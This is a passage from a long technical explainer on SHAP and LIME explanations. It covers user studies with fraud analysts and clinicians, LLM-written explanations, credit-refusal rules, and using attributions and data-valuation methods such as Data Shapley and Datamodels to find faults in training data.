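| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
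| Details, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding SHAP or LIME did not significantly change their accuracy or the revenue lost, and random features did about as well as either. SHAP added 16 seconds per order compared with the score alone. The analysts passed orders to a senior colleague slightly more often with SHAP, and the researchers counted ten minutes for each order passed on, which explains perhaps 6 of the 16 seconds.

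Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue. They wrongly rejected fewer genuine orders but missed more frauds, and the missed frauds were more expensive. These differences could be due to chance, but they show why a study that counts only correct decisions might recommend the wrong tool.

The analysts' confidence was also a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they could tell the difference, but their decisions with the fake ones were no worse.

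Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the same warning signs as the analysts, so an explanation would tell the analysts little they did not already know. In interviews, the analysts said that explanations drew their attention to relevant parts of an order. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features had figured in past decisions, and suggested rearranging the screen so they would not have to scan everything else.

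The analysts in this experiment saw SHAP before the other explanations and the fake ones last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations as they went along. The 500 orders per condition were also too few to rule out a difference in accuracy of four or five percentage points, even if every order is treated as an independent observation. The result is still a reason not to assume that explanations help experts, because the participants were professional analysts reviewing a retailer's past orders.

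### Medicine

In a study discussed by Amarasinghe and colleagues, Lundberg and others asked five anaesthetists to identify patients at risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. The anaesthetists did better when they saw a model's prediction with a SHAP explanation than on their own. Nobody saw the prediction without the explanation, so all of the improvement could have come from the prediction. The second fraud experiment would also have made SHAP look useful if it had only compared order details alone with the score plus SHAP.

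Doctors who receive a SHAP chart need to know how to read it. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a prediction for one patient from a heart disease dataset. The patient's scores add up to −0.19, which Padmanabhan and colleagues describe as a predicted risk about 36% below average. The average prediction is about 0.53, and 0.19 is about 36% of that, so the two figures are consistent. But a doctor who took 36% to mean percentage points would put the patient's risk at 17% instead of about 34%.

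Padmanabhan and colleagues warn researchers not to use SHAP scores to compare patients from different subgroups, and point out that the "average" patient in the data may not resemble a typical clinical case. They also say that explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are likely to be the patients a doctor wants the most help with. But Hwang and colleagues found unstable explanations for confident predictions about borrowers too.

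Time also matters. A reader who had written a thesis on doctors' use of decision-support software commented on Jessica's post that they had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful in acute care, where decisions are urgent. This is an anecdote, but it fits the finding that explanations slowed down the fraud analysts.

### Turning scores into prose

Some developers now give SHAP or LIME scores to a language model and ask it to write an explanation in ordinary sentences. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested how much the scores contribute to these explanations. They trained models to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and asked three language models to explain the forecasts to a non-technical reader. Some prompts included SHAP or LIME scores, while others included only the forecast, the feature values and information about the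 forecasting model's accuracy.

Two language models then graded the 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on several criteria. For the forecasting models that could be used with SHAP and LIME, explanations averaged 4.28 with either method's scores and 4.24 without any. The graders judged that the scores made explanations slightly more useful to experts but not to lay readers. The choice of language model made a much larger difference.

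The high grades for text written without scores are worrying because a language model given a January date can write a sensible paragraph about heating even if the forecasting model hardly used the time of year. Lukassen and colleagues graded accuracy by checking the text against the information in the prompt. When the prompt contained no scores, this check could not show whether the text was true of the forecasting model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the text could be plausible without being faithful to the model.

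No people took part in the grading, and one of the two graders, DeepSeek-R1, had also written some of the explanations. Lukassen and colleagues tried to limit this bias by averaging the two grades, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone made better decisions. People in earlier user studies they mention found such stories convincing, which is a reason for caution if a story goes beyond the scores. For the refused loan applicant, a language model might turn an income score of −0.10 into "a higher income would have improved your chances", which does not follow from the score alone.

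### Who uses explanations

Bhatt and others interviewed people at organisations that used explanation methods, and reported in 2020 that the explanations mostly served the engineers who built the models rather than the people most affected by them. Engineers can investigate a puzzling score by checking the data or running the model again, but a refused applicant usually can't do either.

Explanations also help colleagues persuade each other. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), practitioners described using charts to communicate with operations staff and other teams. One said that teams further from the development work, such as public relations, accepted a model's limitations more easily once explanations had given them some trust in it. Such trust can make a project run more smoothly even if the explanation is unfaithful. Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' first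 study trusted SHAP partly because it was popular, so practitioners may also pass on confidence that nobody has checked.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending is different because the law can require lenders to explain refusals. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

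A lender that uses SHAP can calculate the applicant's scores, combine related features, and report the few that lowered the output most. The commentary gives this practice some support. It does not require a particular method, but it describes two acceptable ones for credit scoring systems. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. When a model adds up separate points for each feature, these differences are exactly the interventional SHAP scores, with the chosen group as the baseline.

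The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose the lender's linear model adds 0.01 for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 0.01 for every £1,000 of debt. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. Applicants as a whole earn £40,000 and owe £4,000 on average, while those who only just passed average £33,000 and £3,000. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant loses 0.10 for income and 0.06 for debt, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who only just passed, the applicant loses 0.03 for income and 0.07 for debt, so the main reason is debt.

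| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.10 |

The main reason is income in the first row and debt in the second. Both answers are correct, and the commentary allows both. The second is probably more useful to the applicant because it covers only the 0.10 that separated them from approval, while the first also includes another 0.10 that they did not need.

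Several things can go wrong between the scores and the letter:

- Observational SHAP can give a negative score to a feature that the model never reads. Reporting that feature would break the requirement to name factors that the lender actually considered.
- The way the lender combines features can change their order. If salary, bonus and overtime score −0.04 each and debt scores −0.07, debt comes first when the lender ranks them separately, but income comes first when the lender adds the three together.
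- A negative score does not show which way to change the feature. The commentary lets lenders name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant, so a letter can comply while leaving the applicant to guess.

In a complex model, features interact, so the model has no separate points for each one, and SHAP has to use a rule to divide the effects of the interactions among them. The result may be a reasonable summary of why the score was low, but it is not the simple subtraction that the commentary describes, and a different value function could produce a different list of reasons. Retraining the model may also change the list, though the letter only has to be right about the model that made the decision.

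European law puts more weight on whether the applicant can understand the explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

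A SHAP score for income does not show how a raise would affect a loan applicant's result, because two models can give income the same score and respond to a raise in opposite ways. The lender could find out by running its model again with a higher income, as in Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations. It could still include a SHAP score to show how the applicant compared with other people.

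Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is worded more broadly. For certain high-risk systems, it provides for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A list of SHAP scores could plausibly help identify those elements. Whether the list would be meaningful depends on what the applicant wants to know, and Günther and colleagues' results suggest that the scores may reveal very little about how the lender treats other applicants.

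### When the lender and the applicant want different things

The discussion so far assumes that the lender wants to give a good explanation. Bordt and others argued in 2022 that methods like SHAP and LIME cannot serve their purpose when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of the paper, distinguished these cases from ones where the two sides share a goal, in a talk that Jessica describes. An engineer and a colleague fixing a model both want the most accurate explanation available. A lender may not, because a refused applicant could use it to make small changes and reapply, or to challenge the decision.

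Such a lender can try several explanations and send the one that suits it, without lying. Different methods explain the same prediction differently, and one method can give very different explanations of almost identical models. In the table above, a lender that did not want to discuss its treatment of postcodes could compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and postcode would disappear from the reasons. The applicant would have no way of knowing that another comparison was possible, or that postcode would have counted against them in it.

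Von Luxburg was not very optimistic about cooperative settings either. She presented *n-Shapley values*, an extension of SHAP that scores single features and combinations of up to n features. If n is at least as large as the largest interaction in the model, these scores recover the model's behaviour exactly. A model with no interactions needs only one score per feature, but a model with 30 features and three-way interactions could need 4,525. Nobody could take in that many scores, so the guarantee is easiest to use on models that people could have understood anyway.

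A regulator could limit the lender's choices by specifying the method, the value function and the comparison group in advance. This would make it harder for the lender to choose a convenient explanation, and would let an auditor with access to the model check the result. The lender could still choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose explanations look best, or build a model designed to make SHAP and LIME produce misleading explanations.

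An auditor who suspects this would do better to test the decisions directly, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and by comparing refusal rates across groups. These tests do not depend on which explanation the lender chooses, but the lender must give the auditor access to the same model it uses on real applicants.

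## Using SHAP and LIME to find faults in the training data

Engineers who check their own employer's model don't have a lender's reasons to mislead, and many use SHAP and LIME to look for faults in the training data. Training copies patterns from the old records into the model, including patterns that exist only because somebody collected or recorded the data badly. If SHAP or LIME gives postcode a high score and nobody can think of a good reason, the Northside records may be faulty.

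Finding faults in the training data requires less of the scores than explaining a decision does. A score only has to point to something worth checking, even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. A false lead wastes a few hours of the engineer's time, but a missed fault can do much more harm because the lender may go on to use the model.

### From a strange score to a confirmed fault

The table shows how four kinds of fault might appear in the lender's scores.

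| Fault | Example | What the scores might show | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | The data include the number of payment reminders, which staff send only after a missed payment | Reminders score far higher than anything else | Find out when staff recorded the value |
| Spurious feature | One branch failed to collect on its loans | Living in Northside lowers the output sharply | Look at how other branches' Northside customers repaid |
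| Coding error | Staff entered missing incomes as £0 | The income score jumps at £0 | Compare the data with the original forms |
| Skewed sample | Most records of self-employed borrowers came from a debt collector | Self-employment lowers the output sharply | Compare the sample with all past borrowers |

A leaked answer is information the lender will not have when it uses the model on new applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was closely correlated with the diagnosis. A model can use such a feature to get excellent test results, because the test data contain the same leak.

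An engineer could search for these faults as follows:

1. Before calculating any scores, write down which features should matter and in which direction.
2. Explain many predictions, including mistakes and unusual cases.
3. Pick out the scores that differ from the expectations in step 1.
4. Change the suspicious feature in some of the inputs and run the model again, to confirm that the model uses it.
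5. Go back to the records and find out why the feature predicts the answer.
6. Correct the data, retrain the model and test it on data from another source.

The first step matters because people easily invent reasons for a pattern once they have seen it. In Kaur and colleagues' study, for example, a data scientist thought a planted jump at age 38 made sense. The fifth step matters because the model would use postcode, and postcode would get the same score, whether a branch had kept bad records or Northside's borrowers really defaulted more often.

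Retraining can also give false reassurance. If the engineer deletes the postcode column, the new model may get the same information from the branch code. Postcode would then have no score, but the bad records would still lower Northside applicants' chances.

### Snow and newsgroup headers

In the best-known demonstration, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

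The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier had mislabeled two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf with no snow in the picture. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
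|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The fault was also easy to see, because LIME scores patches of a photograph and snow fills whole patches, and because people already know that snow is not part of a wolf.

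The same paper describes an accidental fault in a public collection of newsgroup posts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

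To find out how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who compared the classifiers by their accuracy on newsgroup posts would have chosen the worse one, but online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually chose the better one after seeing explanations of predictions for a few posts. In another experiment, workers marked words they thought the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each round of marking took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and three rounds made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages.

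This is stronger evidence than the husky test because it led to better predictions on data from elsewhere. When choosing between the classifiers, workers did better with LIME than with explanations from a simpler method that removed influential words one after another, but they did well with both. The task also suited the workers because they could see that "Posting" had nothing to do with atheism, whereas few people could say whether the sharpness of an X-ray should affect a diagnosis.

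### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. One of their datasets resembled those in the published work. Its 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while its 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from websites and figures in scientific papers. The other dataset came entirely from one region of Spain, though its positive and negative X-rays still came from separate collections.

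The researchers measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a random positive X-ray a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the dataset they had learned from, but 0.76 and 0.70 on X-rays from the other dataset. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, reports that accuracy fell by half. More precisely, the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing.

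DeGrave and colleagues then made heat maps with *Expected Gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images. The method differs from LIME and KernelSHAP but, like them, scores each pixel relative to a baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges and the markers that distinguish a patient's left side from the right. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

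The researchers confirmed that the markers were important by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to about even. The predicted probability for the positive X-ray fell only slightly, to about 99%, but this was still a large change in log odds. The researchers also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and at most four of those swaps had a larger effect than swapping the markers.

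The study is often used as a model for how to confirm a suspicion, which in this case came from the sources of the X-rays rather than from the heat maps. Every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative from another, which anyone could have learned from a list of the sources. The fall in AUC then supported the researchers' suspicion. They could see even the different markers by simply averaging all the X-rays in each collection. The heat maps were mainly useful for suggesting which of the many differences between the collections the networks were using.

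That is still useful, because testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use sex to do well on both without detecting the disease. A heat map might not reveal this shortcut either, since no single patch of an X-ray corresponds to the patient's sex.

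The number of explanations examined also matters. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only after looking at many. If 1% of images have a misleading marker, someone who examines 20 random explanations has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of those images. They would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance.

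Some tests examine the data without explaining a model. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from elsewhere. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate of their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 for the patients from those two systems. The lender could similarly check how well the branch alone predicts repayment.

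*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) extends this idea to properties of the images themselves. Its "detectives" are networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic network could use the same shortcut. The detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. They can detect only the shortcuts they were built to detect, and a shortcut's presence in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it.

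*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduces *AutoQC*, software that also works before training. It summarises a collection of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should check. Preventing faults is better still where researchers can collect new data. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that changing the data affected performance much more than changing the design of the network.

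### Explaining the error instead of the prediction

A SHAP score normally shows how a feature moved the prediction, but not whether the prediction moved closer to the truth. In 2020, Lundberg and others used Shapley's rule to divide up the model's error instead. A negative score then means that the feature reduced the error, and a positive score means that it increased the error.

Suppose operations take three hours in room 6 and one hour in room 13, and half of all operations take place in each room. A model correctly predicts the duration from the room number. Its average prediction is two hours, so the room number's ordinary SHAP score is +1 for room 6 and −1 for room 13. A software update then swaps the two room numbers, and the model now predicts one hour for the three-hour operations and three hours for the one-hour operations.

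| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the room's ordinary SHAP score | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error when the model gets a random room number | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared error when it gets the recorded room number | 0 | 4 |
| Room's score for the error | −2 | +2 |

The ordinary chart looks the same before and after the swap, but the error score changes sign. The overall error also rises noticeably in this small example, but it might barely change with the same mistake in a hospital with dozens of rooms and a model with hundreds of features.

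Lundberg and others tested this on several years of hospital records, using a model that predicted the duration of procedures. They deliberately swapped the numbers of two operating rooms partway through the records. The swap was invisible in a chart of the model's overall error but obvious in the error scores for one of the rooms. The scores for general anaesthesia had a brief spike, which led the researchers to a period of corrupted data that nobody had noticed. The scores for a heart procedure rose gradually, which suggested that the relationship between the procedure and its duration was changing.

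The anaesthesia example is particularly good evidence for using SHAP to check data, because the fault was real and previously unknown. Somebody still has to investigate a pattern like the gradual rise, because the records may be correct and the hospital may have changed how it performs the procedure.

Error scores also can't be calculated until the actual outcomes are known. A hospital knows how long an operation took by the end of the day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. Error scores also can't reveal a fault that affects the recorded outcomes and the predictions in the same way. If a branch keeps recording repaid loans as defaults, a model that has learned to predict defaults there will appear to be right.

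### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can measure how often explanations reveal faults by planting faults in the data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on a network that distinguished birds from dogs. They put every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97% accurate on pictures with no animals.

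The researchers compared the background part of each method's heat maps for these pictures with the same part of its heat maps for the backgrounds alone. The similarity was 0.88 for LIME and 0.78 for KernelSHAP, where 1 means identical. Both methods therefore gave weight to the background, as LIME had in the husky test.

Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers trained one network with the labels of 10% of the training pictures swapped and another with the correct labels, then used both to explain the same pictures. For every method, the two sets of heat maps were similar, with scores between 0.73 and 0.99. A heat map shows which pixels mattered, not whether the label is right, so a map that highlights a dog can look the same whether the label is "dog" or "bird". Methods that score individual training examples are better suited to finding wrong labels.

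Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. The testers saw heat maps from gradient-based methods, but none from LIME or SHAP. Most noticed that the maps for the model with the background fault did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended selling it. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

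In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people could find a fault they did not already suspect. They added one of three signals to images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that the network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many the network reclassified as the first class.

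Gradient-based heat maps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes in images that contained them. The heat maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blurred background has no particular object to highlight, though a test for sharpness, like the one for COVIDx, might detect it.

The study also found many false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged images to a network that ignored the tag, the heat maps still resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81, depending on the method and dataset. An engineer who trusted these maps could delete good data. Removing the tag from a few images and running the network again would show that the tag did not affect its output.

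The researchers compared heat maps from the faulty and sound networks for images without the planted signal. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their figures only partly support this. On X-rays of hands, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers classify as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did look different. A better argument for their conclusion is that an engineer normally has only one network, and nothing in a heat map of an untagged X-ray suggests that a tag would change the prediction.

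*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious features. It also compares explanations from faulty models with those from sound models. A clear difference between the two sets would show that the explanations contain useful information, but people without a sound model for comparison might not be able to use it.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

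| What participants saw with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. That conclusion is fair if an effective explanation should make people reject a faulty model. But heat maps and concept scores lowered the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering it for the sound one, a modest benefit that might be enough to make an engineer look further.

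This second study did not test LIME or SHAP, so its results apply to them only indirectly. Both would have the same difficulty with an image that lacks the signal, because greying out patches of an untagged X-ray never adds a tag. KernelSHAP might add one if some of its background images had tags. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, a 2021 paper, also warns that tests of this kind may not transfer to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of faulty datasets and models.

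### Whether the scores describe the data

Some researchers go beyond looking for faults and use the scores to learn about the data in general. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One such paper claimed that its SHAP scores showed which smartphone features customers prefer.

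To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features. They trained black-box models on the data and checked whether the SHAP and LIME scores had the same signs as the true weights, ranked the features in the same order and identified the most important ones. Both methods usually failed, and did worse with more features. They could fail even when the features were independent, the model was accurate and the data included everything relevant.

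Even in a linear model, SHAP gives a helpful feature such as income a negative score for every applicant below the average. If a few very high earners pull the average up so far that most applicants are below it, most income scores will be negative, and an engineer might search the training data for a coding error that doesn't exist.

Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP score by the person's difference from the average. For the refused applicant, a score of −0.10 divided by a difference of −10 (in thousands of pounds) gives 0.01, the model's weight for each £1,000 of income. The result is less reliable for people very close to the average, because the divisor is near zero. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not.

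None of these repairs removed the problem, and correlated features made it worse. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME only to generate hypotheses about the data, then test those hypotheses in other ways. Searching for faults fits this advice if the engineer treats a strange score as a reason to check the records, not as proof that they are wrong.

### Faults that leave no strange score

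SHAP and LIME are most likely to expose a fault that is concentrated in one visible feature, strong enough for the model to learn, and odd enough for someone to question. Leaked header words and snow meet all three conditions, but many serious faults do not.

Errors spread evenly through the recorded outcomes, for example, don't show up in a SHAP chart. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list a random 10% of repaid loans as defaults and 10% of defaults as repaid. A group with a true repayment rate of 90% would then appear to repay 82% of the time, and a group with a true rate of 40% would appear to repay 42% of the time. A model that fits these records exactly would return 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the true probability of repayment. Every SHAP score would be 20% closer to zero than it should be, but the signs and the order of the features would be the same. Income, for instance, would score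 −0.08 instead of −0.10.

The chart can also look normal when a group is missing from the training data. If the lender has never lent to anyone under 25, its old records contain nobody of that age to explain. Age might have a low score because it made little difference among existing borrowers. The model will still return a number for a 22-year-old applicant, but it may be badly wrong. Comparing the number of past borrowers and current applicants in each age group would reveal the gap without any explanation method.

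Faults are hardest to notice when they affect features that should matter. Suppose the lender updates borrowers' incomes every year and keeps only the latest figure. Some borrowers lost their jobs after taking out a loan, stopped repaying and now have a low income on record. The model learns that low income strongly predicts default, partly because losing a job caused both. Income gets the highest score, as the lender's staff expected, so they have no reason to check when the figures were recorded. The model will be less accurate for new applicants than it was in testing, because their recorded incomes can't reflect job losses that haven't happened yet.

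## Scoring the training examples themselves

SHAP and LIME scores do not identify which records are faulty. *Data valuation* scores each training example by how much it helps or harms the trained model. Some data valuation methods use the mathematics of SHAP and LIME, but the calculation differs from running either one on a finished model.

| Method | What it leaves out | What it does next | What the scores explain |
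|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | Features of one applicant | Runs the finished model on altered inputs | That applicant's prediction |
| Data Shapley | Past borrowers' records | Trains new models | The model's accuracy |
| Datamodels | Past borrowers' records | Trains new models | One applicant's prediction |

The last two methods are meant to identify what in the training records led the model to score people this way. They need more access than SHAP and LIME because they require those records and the program that learned from them.

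### Records as players

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed *Data Shapley*, which keeps Shapley's formula but treats training examples as the players. The payoff for a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on them, usually its accuracy on separate validation data. Researchers call the rule that assigns these payoffs the *utility function*, and it corresponds to SHAP's value function.

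Suppose the lender has two correct records, a and b, and a mislabelled one, c.

| Records used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| a alone, or b alone | 0.8 |
| c alone | 0.4 |
| a and b | 0.9 |
| c with either a or b | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.8 |

Record c lowers accuracy by 0.1 if it joins first, 0.2 if it joins second and 0.1 if it joins last. Each happens in two of the six orders, so its score is −0.8/6, or −0.133. Record a adds 0.3 if it joins first (two orders), 0.1 after b alone, 0.2 after c alone and 0.2 if it joins last (two orders). Its score is 1.3/6, or 0.217, and b gets the same. The three scores add up to 0.3, which is the accuracy with all the records minus the accuracy with none.

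Leave-one-out, which removes one record and retrains the model, would give a and b 0.2 each and c −0.1. It works well enough here but handles duplicates badly. If a and b were copies, and a model trained without c had an accuracy of 0.8 with either or both of them, removing one copy would not change the accuracy, so leave-one-out would score both at zero. Data Shapley would give each copy 0.15.

### Training fewer models

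The exact calculation trains a model on every subset, which means 16,384 models for only 14 examples. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the scores by sampling:

1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, training a new model after each addition.
3. Credit each example with the change in performance on the validation data.
4. Once performance is close to that of the full dataset, stop and give the remaining examples zero.
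5. Repeat with other orders and average the results.

On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, the estimates correlated at 0.98 or higher with the exact scores. But a complete pass through 1,000 examples requires training 1,000 models, and the method needs many passes. Stopping each pass after a quarter of the examples gave rankings that correlated at about 0.8 with those from complete passes.

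Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact shortcut for one kind of model. A *K-nearest-neighbour* classifier labels a new case according to the K most similar training examples, so training it only means storing the data. To score N examples against one validation case, the method sorts them from nearest to farthest. Write mᵢ = 1 if the label of the i-th nearest example matches the validation case, and 0 if it does not. The farthest example scores m_N / N, and the others follow from the farthest inwards:

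sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

Suppose K is 1 and the validation case is a borrower who repaid. Of three past borrowers, the nearest defaulted and the other two repaid. The farthest scores 1/3, the middle one also scores 1/3 because it has the same label as the farthest, and the nearest scores 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The scores sum to zero because the classifier uses only the nearest record and gets this case wrong.

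Averaging over many validation cases gives the final scores. Sorting is fast enough that Jia and colleagues could test their method on up to ten million examples, and their exact method was up to 1,000 times faster than sampling. However, the scores describe each record's value to a nearest-neighbour classifier. A lender that uses a tree ensemble would have to assume that the same records help or harm its own model.

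Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid that assumption for large neural networks. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. Their method, *In-Run Data Shapley*, divides the change in validation error at each step among the examples in the batch, then adds up each example's credit over the whole run. In the simplest version, the credit for one step is approximately

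step size × (gradient of the error on the example · gradient of the validation error)

A gradient lists how fast an error changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The credit is positive if adjusting the weights to fit this example better also reduces the error on the validation data. A more accurate version accounts for the other examples in the batch, so near-copies share credit. On GPT-2 small, the simple version added almost nothing to the training time, and the more accurate one roughly doubled it.

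These scores describe one training run, whereas retraining methods average over the models that the learning program might produce. This suits the refused applicant, because one particular model produced the refusal. But every step in the calculation starts from weights that the full dataset produced, so the scores do not directly measure what would happen if the lender deleted a record and retrained. The method also needs the validation data before training starts, and as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, some teams choose that data only after training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the network during training and using them to approximate the scores.

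### Datamodels, the counterpart of LIME

LIME switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the black box's outputs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, do the same with training examples. They choose one input, such as the refused applicant, train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for that input. Then they fit a linear regression that predicts the output based on which examples were in the subset. They use Lasso because they assume that most training examples have no effect on any given prediction.

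The three-record example shows how this relates to Data Shapley. Fitting a line to the accuracies of all eight subsets, with equal weights and no Lasso penalty, gives

accuracy ≈ 0.55 + 0.20a + 0.20b − 0.15c

where each letter is 1 if the record is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The formula predicts 0.95 for a and b together, when the true figure is 0.9, and is exactly right for all three. Its coefficients differ slightly from the Data Shapley scores because, as with LIME and KernelSHAP, the two methods weight the subsets differently.

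Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each network took about 17 seconds to train. The linear formulas predicted the average outputs of networks trained on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. This accuracy is surprising because training a neural network is a highly nonlinear process.

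The formulas' predictions were also useful for subsets unlike the random halves. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made networks get the answer wrong. Changing the labels of 35 images did the same. A lender with such a formula could find the records that most lowered an applicant's score, predict the effect of deleting them by adding their coefficients, and retrain once to check.

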